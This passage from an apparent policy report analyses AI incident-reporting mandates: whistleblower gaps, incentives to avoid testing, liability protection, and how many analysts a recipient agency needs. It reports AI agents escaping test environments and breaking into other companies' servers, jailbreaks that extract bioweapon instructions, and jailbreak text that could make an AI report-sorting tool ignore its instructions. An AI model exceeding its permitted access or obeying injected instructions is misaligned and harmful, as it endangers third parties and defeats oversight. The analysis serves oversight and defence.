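These protections have two important gaps. The first is SB 53's high threshold for what counts as a catastrophic risk. An employee who told the Attorney General about a break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not of every danger. A former engineer at xAI has sued the company in California, claiming it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks of its chatbot, Grok (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired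 Over Safety Warnings*). Concerns about bias, at least, would rarely meet SB 53's threshold.

The other gap is that outside evaluators are not on the list of protected recipients. This became relevant around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. OpenAI called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

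The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, the independent evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI monitorable, and the three said in a letter that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

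The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not specified what information it says the researchers mishandled, and a company can have good reasons to control what it shares, even with a trusted evaluator. But whichever account is correct, the dismissals could deter other employees from speaking openly. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who do not know which rule the three allegedly broke cannot tell what is safe to say to METR.

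SB 53 would probably not have protected what they told METR, though it might have if they had sent the same information to the Attorney General. A reporting mandate could close this gap by protecting any employee or contractor who gives safety information to the official recipient or to an evaluator the developer has engaged. Developers could still set rules for handling the most dangerous details, but would have to state them in advance.

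### How far a duty on developers alone would help

A law that required only developers to report, and only about their own models, would avoid much of what worries researchers in China. Outside testers would not have to notify the state, and they could publish after the usual 90 days and tell a foreign coordinator. Under a similar rule for software, Chen's email to Apache would have been lawful, and no further report would have been required.

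The words "their own models" are essential because many of the people who find flaws in one company's model work for another. Researchers at Google found the method that made ChatGPT repeat its training data, and researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. Google and Amazon also develop models, so a law requiring developers to report every flaw they knew of would have put them in Alibaba's position, with a duty to tell the government about flaws in a competitor's product. Their lawyers might then have advised them not to test competitors' models.

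This limit on the duty doesn't help a tester who doesn't want her findings to reach the government at all. She may have more reason to hold back than a software researcher does, because the evidence of a jailbreak often looks like evidence of a crime. To prove that a model will explain how to make a biological weapon, she has to ask it how and save the answer. Under the White House directive of October 2026, the company that receives this evidence has also been told to cooperate fully with law enforcement.

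A mandate could reduce this fear by letting developers leave the finder's name out of their reports and by barring prosecutors from using a report against someone who had tested in good faith. Developers cannot grant the second protection, so Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments provide it by statute or by a published policy on prosecutions. A mandate also gives developers a new reason to keep outsiders away, because every valid report could create a legal duty. Requiring developers to offer a safe harbour would help to counter this.

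Some researchers would still stay silent, particularly about products whose makers report to a government the researchers consider hostile. Nobody has measured how many. The EU's reporting rules, which took effect in September 2026, bind makers but not researchers. If software companies published monthly counts of outsiders' reports from before and after that date, broken down by country, lawmakers could see whether a duty on makers alone discourages researchers from reporting flaws.

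## Penalties, liability and the incentive not to look

A company can report only what it knows, and most reporting deadlines start when it discovers or confirms a problem. A company that would rather not report can therefore limit what it knows by running fewer tests, deleting records sooner or putting off deciding that an odd result is a flaw. None of this requires lying, and to an outsider it may look like an ordinary budget decision.

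The incentive not to look is a bigger problem for AI than for many cyber incidents. Criminals who lock a hospital's files reveal themselves to demand a ransom, but a developer may never learn that its agent broke into a stranger's server unless the developer checks. Anthropic found four such break-ins in 2026 by going through its own test records, and a broad mandate would have required it to report each one.

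### When testing stops paying

Suppose the invented San Francisco company is deciding whether to run an extra test on a new agent before release. These numbers are also invented:

- **T**, the cost of the test, is $200,000.
- **q**, the chance that the agent has a serious flaw, is 20%. The test would find it.
- **F**, the cost of fixing the flaw, is $1 million.
- **s**, the chance that an undiscovered flaw causes an incident, is 25%.
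- **H**, what an incident would cost the company in compensation and lost customers, is $20 million.
- **K** is what it costs the company to know about the flaw, apart from fixing it.

If the company doesn't test, its expected loss is 20% × 25% × $20 million, or $1 million. If it tests, it pays for the test and has a 20% chance of also paying F and K. Testing therefore pays as long as:

K < s × H − F − T ÷ q

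With these numbers, testing stops paying when K exceeds $3 million.

K depends on what the company does with the result. If it reports the flaw, it expects lawsuits and regulatory action to cost $4 million. If it fixes the flaw but conceals it, there is a 25% chance that regulators find out and impose the maximum fine. The table shows the company's total expected cost for two sizes of fine, with and without a law that protects reports and cuts the cost of reporting to $1 million.

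| Maximum fine | Are reports protected? | Test and report | Test and conceal | Do not test | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No | $1.2 million | $450,000 | $1 million | Test and conceal |
| $20 million | No | $1.2 million | $1.4 million | $1 million | Do not test |
| $1 million | Yes | $600,000 | $450,000 | $1 million | Test and conceal |
| $20 million | Yes | $600,000 | $1.4 million | $1 million | Test and report |

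Without protection, no fine makes the company both test and report. If the fine is below $12 million, the company tests and conceals what it finds. Above that, concealing a flaw and reporting it both cost too much, so the company stops testing. With protection, any fine above $4 million makes it do both.

Real companies also test because their customers expect it and their engineers want the product to work, so few would stop completely. They are more likely to drop the tests whose results could be most awkward. The example also counts harm to other people only where the company has to pay for it. If an incident cost the company $30 million instead of $20 million, it would test and report under the higher fine even without protection. Liability for the harm itself therefore encourages testing, while liability that arises from the report discourages it.

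### Evidence of concealment and missing records

Legal risk can make companies write less down, and the clearest evidence of this comes from investigations of cyberattacks. For *Lessons Lost* (2023), Woods, Böhme and colleagues interviewed 69 experts on responding to such attacks. They found that lawyers who direct these investigations often advise technical staff not to write down recommended repairs or produce a formal report. The lawyers have reason to worry about such documents, because in 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to give a security firm's report on its data breach to people suing it. Interviews cannot show how common this advice is, but it keeps companies from recording the analysis that a government would want from a mandatory report.

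Unreported incidents are usually impossible to count, but the FBI came close in one case. For seven months, it had secret access to the systems of Hive, a gang that locked victims' files for ransom, and could see whom the gang had attacked. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in January 2023 that only about 20% of the victims had reported a problem to law enforcement. Many had no duty to report, so the figure measures how reluctant victims were to report rather than how many broke the law.

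Companies may be most reluctant to disclose an incident when it is serious. In a 2018 study of listed American companies, Amir, Levi and Livne found that share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered an attack the company had withheld, compared with 0.7% when companies disclosed attacks themselves. Investors may have been reacting partly to the concealment, but the researchers concluded that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks.

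An ongoing investigation can make a company even less willing to report a problem. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach at the company. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a crime.

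None of this proves that a reporting mandate makes companies test less. Tests a company decides not to run leave no record, and nobody has compared testing before and after a mandate took effect.

The evidence on AI is mostly about late disclosure. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, says that developers revealed some of their agents' breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, points out in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public has learned of recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, hacked companies and developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already require reporting. GovAI sees this as a sign of important gaps in those requirements. In most cases, though, the developers'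 silence was probably legal. California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

### Limits on using a report against its author

American law already protects some companies that report cyber incidents. Under CIRCIA, a 2022 law whose reporting rule is still unfinished, nobody will be able to sue a company solely for submitting a report. Courts may not accept the report, or any document the company created only to prepare it, as evidence. Regulators generally may not use information obtained solely through a report to take action against the company, unless they let companies file with CISA instead of reporting to them separately.

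The protection applies only if the company comes forward. If CISA believes a company has hidden an incident, it can ask for information and, after 72 hours without an adequate answer, issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, the Justice Department can take it to court. CISA may give prosecutors and regulators what it learns through a subpoena. CIRCIA sets no fine for a missed report, so a company's main reason to report on time is to limit how the government can use the information.

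Another law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, lets companies voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other and the federal government, and shields them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing, as EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) explains. For example, a bank may monitor its own network for intruders without breaking wiretapping rules, and then warn other banks about what it finds.

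As of early December 2026, the 2015 Act is in force, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it. Congress has already let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want its protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). They are trying to attach the extension to the annual defence bill, but a standoff in Congress has lasted more than a year (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

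A company keeps its protection for information it shares before the Act expires. But a lawyer advising a company in November could not say whether it would be protected for a warning sent at Christmas. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned that the Act's expiry could materially change the risks of voluntary disclosure.

Even if Congress renews the Act, it would cover AI flaws unevenly. A description of how an AI agent got into another company's server would probably count as a cyber threat indicator, because the definition includes methods of defeating security controls. But the definition refers to controls that protect computer systems and their data. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent threatens neither, so a developer that shared it probably could not rely on the Act's protections.

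### Fines and duties to test in European software law

The EU relies more on fines. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a software maker that fails to report an actively exploited vulnerability can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, though they still have to report. The fines are scheduled to start in December 2027, 15 months after the reporting duty began. This gives makers time to learn the system, but until then the Act gives them little financial reason to admit an embarrassing attack.

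The Act also provides that merely notifying the authorities does not increase a maker's liability. This protection is much weaker than CIRCIA's. It stops a customer from arguing that a report is itself a wrong, but does not expressly prevent the report from being used as evidence in court.

From December 2027, makers must also test their products' security regularly. This addresses the incentive not to look, because a maker that avoids finding vulnerabilities will be breaking the law. In the San Francisco example, with a $20 million fine for concealment and no protection for reports, testing and reporting costs the company only $200,000 more than not testing. An expected penalty above $200,000 for skipping the test would change its decision.

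But a company can satisfy a vague testing duty with an easy test. Someone then has to judge whether the test was good enough, which is harder than checking whether a report was filed on time. The EU's AI Act has the same problem. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail, and to document that work. A developer could formally comply by testing one agent at a time, and miss behavior like that of OpenAI's agents when they worked together.

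A bill from US Senator Mark Warner, the Secure AI Development Act, would replace voluntary government access to new models with a mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker. A developer could no longer avoid learning about a dangerous capability by choosing not to test for it, at least for models the review covers. The NSA would also learn about capabilities it might want to use itself.

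### What AI developers risk by staying silent

California's maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The San Francisco company, with $2 billion in annual revenue, earns that in less than five hours. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but only large developers face this fine if they don't. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests but, unlike CIRCIA, doesn't ban their use as evidence. California therefore combines a small penalty for concealment with weak protection for reports, which is the combination that led the company in the example to test and conceal.

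The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. For the San Francisco company, the maximum would be $60 million. A fine of that size is large enough to affect a decision about reporting, but it is a weaker deterrent because it is unclear which incidents the Act covers. A company is less likely to fear a fine if it can reasonably argue that it had nothing to report.

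In October the White House ordered developers to report rogue behaviour but named no penalty for failing to do so. Its task force warned, according to Stan, that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Companies can't predict from this how they would be punished. A cautious company may report everything, while another may conclude that the government will punish only incidents that reach the newspapers, and that it is safest to keep its own incidents out of them.

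In the same month, the administration said it preferred lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but experts doubted that American law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). For example, the main federal anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta argue that when an AI system acts by itself, no one can be identified as clearly responsible, and that developers are mostly not responsible for such attacks. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays for the damage.

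This uncertainty reduces the incentive to test. If victims could rarely recover their losses, so that an incident cost the San Francisco company only $8 million, testing would not be worth the expense even if reporting were free. Draft legislation that a House Democrat released in October would strengthen the incentive by making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for addressing catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

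### The task force's turn to leniency

The task force changed its approach on 12 November, when its officials recommended at a White House meeting that federal agencies ease liability to encourage AI companies to disclose incidents (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, gives more detail, citing an official who asked for anonymity because the meeting was private. The official said that agencies' old standards for acting on cybersecurity incidents might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information. The task force therefore urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer.

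In the Reuters account of the meeting, by contrast, the officials discussed how critical infrastructure operators, such as banks and power companies, could report vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences". Reuters quotes no promise to AI developers, but it reports that Emil Michael described progress on national reporting standards for them. Both accounts may be accurate, since the meeting could have covered both groups, but neither describes a rule that a company could cite in court. EconoTimes notes that the discussion produced no new legal protection.

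If agencies followed the advice, they would remove only part of the risk. Federal regulators can promise restraint, but they cannot stop state attorneys general, European authorities or private plaintiffs from taking action. Suppose federal regulators account for $1.5 million of the $4 million that the San Francisco company expects a report to cost. Removing their share would make testing and reporting slightly cheaper than not testing. But testing and keeping quiet would still cost the company less than reporting, unless it faced a substantial penalty for not reporting.

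Federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty, but the policy lasts only 12 months. If a company reports an incident in March 2027 and the policy ends that November, the company needs to know whether the agency can then use the report against it. A useful promise would cover every report filed during the 12 months, no matter when the agency considered acting on it.

### The EU's response to OpenAI's report

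OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, but after it did, the office opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Other developers may conclude that reporting an incident is risky when they aren't sure they have to. Once the Commission formally requests information, it can also fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers, so a short voluntary report can lead to much stricter obligations. But OpenAI could not have kept the break-in entirely private, because Hugging Face had already disclosed it and was likely to keep looking for whoever was responsible. Deciding whether to report would be harder for a developer whose agent had broken into a company that never noticed.

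The Commission has good reasons to investigate. The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their models, and a break-in by a developer's own agents is evidence that something went wrong. GovAI adds that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent outside investigation after an incident. OpenAI agreed to a limited one, which produced useful lessons but left important questions open. To get a full account without discouraging future reports, the Commission could state publicly that it will not fine companies for gaps in a prompt first report but may still fine them for poor safeguards.

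### Protecting the report without excusing the conduct

Critics can argue that legal protection rewards carelessness, because a developer can save money by skimping on its test environment and, if an agent escapes, avoid the consequences by filing a report.

The objection is right about immunity that covers the incident itself. Suppose the San Francisco company could avoid most of the cost of an incident by reporting it promptly, which cut the expected cost of an undiscovered flaw from $5 million to $1 million. Not testing would then cost the company $200,000 on average, no more than the test itself, so it would have no financial reason to test even if it could report a flaw for free.

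The law can instead protect only the report. If an agent copies files from a stranger's server, the server's owner could not use the developer's report as evidence, but could still sue over the break-in and prove it in other ways. Regulators could still punish the developer for leaving its agents connected to the internet. Because the developer would still face lawsuits and penalties over incidents, it would still have a reason to test. CIRCIA takes this approach, protecting only the report and records created solely for it.

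American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not impose a penalty, even if it learns of the violation from another source. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or pilots with a recent violation. Lawmakers could set similar conditions for AI developers, so that a company whose models escaped three times from the same faulty test environment would be protected only for the first escape.

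AI incidents make it harder to protect a report without also shielding the conduct it describes. After an ordinary break-in, the victim can investigate its own computers and may find out what happened. When an AI agent is responsible, the developer holds most of the evidence, including the transcripts that show what the agent was trying to do. A victim who cannot use the report may not know whom to sue. A law that protects reports should therefore also require developers to tell the victim about the incident, preserve the transcripts and hand them over if a court orders it.

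## What staff and systems a recipient needs

A report protects people only after someone at the recipient reads it, assesses it and tells those who can act on it. OpenAI's email about the Medicare flaw, for example, sat unread for almost 36 hours. If a law produces thousands of reports, the recipient needs enough staff and equipment to handle them.

### From receipt to published totals

Suppose a law required the invented San Francisco company to report the 1 March jailbreak that gets its model to explain how to make a biological weapon. An official first has to receive the report through a secure channel and confirm that the company sent it. Confirming the sender is easy if companies have registered their representatives, as software makers do on the EU platform that ENISA runs. In California, the reporting portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* is also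 open to the public, so someone could file a false report to embarrass a competitor.

The official then checks whether the agency already knows about the flaw. For software, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme catalogues publicly known vulnerabilities and gives each one a number, so two companies can tell that they are discussing the same one. No numbering system for AI flaws is as widely used, and two jailbreaks with different wording may work for the same reason. An analyst may have to try both on the model to find out.

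| Step | Skill needed | Do staff have to reproduce the model's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | Running a secure system and answering it at any hour | No |
| Authenticate it | Checking identities; knowing whom to call at each developer | Only to test a stranger's claim |
| Remove duplicates | Knowing how models fail | Often, for jailbreaks |
| Judge severity | Testing models; expertise in biology, hacking or whatever the report concerns | Usually, for jailbreaks and capabilities |
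| Warn others | Writing a warning that doesn't reveal the method | Yes, to learn which other models have the flaw |
| Follow up | Testing models; reading logs | Yes, to see whether the repair works |
| Publish totals | Statistics; legal judgement about what to leave out | No |

To reproduce a jailbreak, the agency needs the version of the model that the company tested and the filters around it, because the developer may change either at any time. A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so an analyst may have to run the prompt a hundred times to learn whether it works in 5% of attempts or 50%. A biologist then has to judge whether the model's instructions would produce a weapon, and the agency has to guard the answers as carefully as the prompt.

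Analysts can't repeat an incident like the Hugging Face break-in on someone else's server, so they have to reconstruct it from the developer's records. The federal practices of October 2026 would help because, as Hoefer notes, they call for developers to keep tamper-resistant logs.

An agency without any of these skills could forward and count reports, but it would have to accept each developer's own opinion of how serious its flaw was.

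### What happened when software bodies fell behind

NIST's National Vulnerability Database takes the entries in the CVE catalogue and adds severity scores and details of the affected products, as MeriTalk explains. Hospitals, for example, can use scanning tools that rely on these details to find which of their computers need a patch. In February 2024, NIST sharply reduced this work and a backlog formed. NIST hired a contractor in May and expected to clear the backlog by the end of September, but it never did.

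In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry. According to The Hacker News (2026), it now analyses only vulnerabilities that meet certain criteria, such as appearing in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited. NIST moved every unanalysed entry published before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", but may still analyse some of them (NIST, 2026). Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

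Submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to a NIST figure reported in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026). The number of new entries published each year grew less, from about 18,000 to about 48,000. SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026) reports that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier.

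NIST's backlog did less damage than a similar one would under a reporting mandate. CVE entries are public, so security companies could analyse many of those that NIST had not. If an agency leaves a confidential report unread, nobody else can analyse it.

On 15 April 2025, MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme under a contract with CISA, warned that the programme's funding would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. Some members of the programme's board, worried about relying on one government, announced a foundation to take it over. A lapse would be worse for a mandatory system, because companies would still have to report unfixed flaws to a recipient with no staff to read or protect the reports.

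CISA lost about 1,000 of its roughly 3,400 employees during 2025. That leaves fewer people to handle reports under CIRCIA, or any reports about AI that a future law might require.

### More vulnerabilities, and more false reports, from AI

In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. In April, Anthropic announced that a stronger model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, most still unpatched, in widely used software. The CVE catalogue doesn't reliably show which vulnerabilities AI found, so it is unclear how much of the catalogue's growth this year comes from AI. But a single AI developer can now produce enough valid reports to occupy many software makers at once.

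AI also makes it easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. The maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026. Fewer than one in 20 of the reports they received in 2025 described a real vulnerability, and many of the rest were AI-written. Curl could discourage bad reports by removing the reward, but a government that punishes companies for failing to report can't do this. A cautious company could use AI to write up every odd result its testers see.

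### CISA's forecast and the first months of the EU platform

When CISA proposed its CIRCIA rule in April 2024, it estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organisations, which would file 210,525 reports by the end of 2033. CISA then expected reporting to begin in 2026, which works out to about 26,000 reports a year. It estimated that the rule would cost companies $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion. The government would spend about $5,700 per report, including the cost of building the system and explaining the rule to companies. The final rule may cover fewer organisations, and CISA made the estimate before it lost almost a third of its staff.

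The EU's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities probably produces far fewer reports. CISA added only 245 vulnerabilities to its catalogue of exploited ones in 2025, about one for every 200 new CVE entries. The EU total could be several times that, because more than one maker may report the same vulnerability and makers must also report severe incidents. ENISA had apparently not published a count by early December 2026.

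Most of what is known about the platform's first months concerns its preparation. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) noted on 3 September that the platform was still unavailable, eight days before companies had to use it. ENISA was still revising its user guidance on 10 September. The platform opened on time, and *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) confirmed on 14 September that it was live. When ENISA upgraded the platform on 4 November, it was still updating the documentation to match. None of this shows that any report was lost, but makers had almost no time to practise before the 24-hour deadline took effect.

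The EU's design also takes more staff time because many recipients read each notification (ENISA, *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, 2026). If a program is on sale in all 27 countries, and ENISA and each country's recipient spend an hour on the report, that adds up to 28 hours before anyone acts on the flaw. Lawmakers could avoid this for AI by having one agency analyse each report and send the others its conclusions.

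### How well equipped the AI recipients are

| Recipient | Staff | Annual budget | Published count of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Two posts proposed for SB 53 | $618,000 proposed for SB 53 | None yet; first annual report due on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work | No separate figure for incident reports | Apparently none |
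| NIST's AI centre | Small teams | $10 million for all its work | None; no law yet requires developers to report to it |

California's figures come from the governor's proposed budget for 2026–27, as set out in the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The two posts would handle both the incident reports and the confidential risk summaries that large developers submit. The Office has 1,914 posts in total. The state's Department of Justice, which enforces the law, would get eight posts and $2.2 million. In March, the committee's staff recommended postponing a decision on both proposals.

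The sum for the Office is smaller than legislators had expected. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) estimated that the Office's costs might reach the low millions of dollars a year. In an earlier version of the bill, reports would have gone to the Department of Justice, which told the Legislature it would need eight people: lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. None of the eight would have had testing models as their main job, though the department also planned to pay outside consultants.

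The Office's portal belongs to its Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose staff can probably help with reports of break-ins. Industry groups warned the legislature that the Office would also have to protect the risk summaries from criminals and foreign adversaries. That work could occupy a full-time employee.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, under which the state trusts developers to manage risks and disclose what they find, and public bodies verify it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect choices made now, including how the Office sorts information about incidents, to shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also want the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to improve its ability to evaluate models.

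With two posts, the Office can do little verification. It can check that a report is complete and ask the developer questions, but it would need outside help to find out whether a model behaves as the developer claims. It may be starting to hire for this work, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote the study, has moved there from Oxford.

The Office's first annual public report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the Office to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. There are so few frontier developers that even the total number of incidents could identify one of them. If the Office reported a single incident in a month when only one company had been in the news, readers would guess which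 company it was.

The EU's AI Office has far more people, but they also write guidance, fund research and supervise developers. In 2025 it sought contractors, for about €9 million, to help assess dangerous capabilities and other serious risks. It can therefore buy some of the skill needed to reproduce a model's behaviour, but contractors may take longer than its own staff to start on an urgent report.

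NIST's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has the right skills but receives no compulsory reports, which makes it in some ways the reverse of California's Office. NIST describes small teams that include software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biological security specialists, and measurement scientists. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people consider the centre's technical staff among the best in Washington. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June 2026 export controls took the model offline, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision to impose the controls. Even a recipient that judges severity well achieves little if the officials who decide what to do ignore its findings.

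The centre is also unstable. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), in April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and its officials now informally report to a White House office. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

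The House Science Committee approved a bill in June that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the funding to $100 million but withdrew it because, FedScoop reports, he thought nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

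### How many analysts a mandate requires

A rough calculation can narrow that uncertainty, at least for incident reports. The number of analysts is the total hours of work in a year divided by the hours that one analyst can spend on reports. All the following assumptions are guesses:

- Twenty developers have to report.
- An analyst has 1,500 hours a year for reports, after holidays, training and meetings.
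- Every report takes one hour to log, authenticate and read.
- A test that tries to reproduce the model's behaviour takes 12 hours.
- A full investigation, including warnings to others and follow-up, takes 120 hours.
- Under a narrow trigger, which covers only serious incidents, each developer files two reports a year and every report needs a full investigation.
- Under a broad trigger, which adds jailbreaks and near misses, each developer files 300. One in five needs a test, and one in 50 needs a full investigation as well.

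| | Narrow trigger | Broad trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | 40 | 6,000 |
| First reading | 40 hours | 6,000 hours |
| Tests | Part of the investigations | 14,400 hours |
| Full investigations | 4,800 hours | 14,400 hours |
| Total | 4,840 hours | 34,800 hours |
| Analysts | 3.2 | 23.2 |

The broad trigger produces 150 times as many reports but needs only about seven times as many analysts, because most reports take an hour. The number of analysts depends heavily on how many reports need a test. If two in five did, the agency would need almost ten more people.

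For the narrow trigger, staffing depends more on opening hours than on the number of reports. A year has 8,760 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes about six people. A recipient of urgent warnings therefore needs at least six analysts, even if the reports would occupy only three. The analysts could investigate old reports while waiting for new ones.

California's two posts would provide 3,000 hours a year, enough for about 25 full investigations. Reports could arrive at any time, though, and the posts would cover only a third of the hours in a year. That may be enough for now, since no AI breakout had clearly met the state's definition by the end of November 2026. It would not be enough if California broadened the trigger for reports without adding staff.

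At the $309,000 per post that California proposed, the 23.2 analysts would cost about $7.2 million a year. At CISA's $5,700 per report, 6,000 reports would cost $34 million. The $34 million estimate is probably too high for 20 developers, because CISA's cost per report includes dealing with hundreds of thousands of organisations. But even $7.2 million would take up most of the NIST centre's present budget.

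Some weeks would also be much busier than these averages. If someone published a jailbreak that worked on every major model, 500 reports might arrive in a few days. If the agency tested and investigated the same proportions of them as usual, they would take 2,900 hours, or more than four weeks of work for the whole team. The agency would need to borrow people who already had security clearance and access to the models.

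### Using AI to sort the reports

AI could do some of this work. In a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished in August 2025, automated systems found 54 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Models have improved greatly since then. A tool that can find a software error can usually also check whether a reported one is real, by running the program to see if it crashes.

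Under the broad trigger, first reading takes 6,000 of the 34,800 hours, so a perfect sorting tool would replace only four of the 23 analysts. Having AI run the tests would save more, for example by trying a jailbreak hundreds of times on ten different models. If AI did 90% of the first reading and three-quarters of the testing, the agency would need about 12 analysts.

The harder problem is finding the serious reports that the tool rejects. Suppose the tool recognises 95% of the 120 serious reports and wrongly flags 5% of the other 5,880. Analysts would receive a manageable 408 reports, 114 of them serious, but the 5,592 rejected reports would include six serious ones. If analysts read a random tenth of the rejected reports, they would probably find at most one of the six. They would do better to read every report that the developer had rated more severe than the tool did, though they would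 still miss any that both had underrated. Anthropic had a similar problem in July 2026, when the AI-run search of its test records missed one of the four break-ins.

Jailbreak reports can also disrupt an AI tool used to sort incoming reports, because they contain text designed to make a model ignore its instructions. A jailbreak might accidentally cause the sorting tool to score the report as trivial, and an attacker could try this deliberately through California's public portal. The tool should therefore not be able to close reports, send messages or open other reports.

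The agency would also have to choose whose model to use. If it sent confidential reports to a commercial service, one developer's computers would process descriptions of its competitors' unfixed flaws. The agency could run an openly available model on its own machines instead, but the best of these are Chinese and some months behind the strongest commercial models. It could also ask an American developer to install a model on government computers, and use a second company's model to check any report about that developer.
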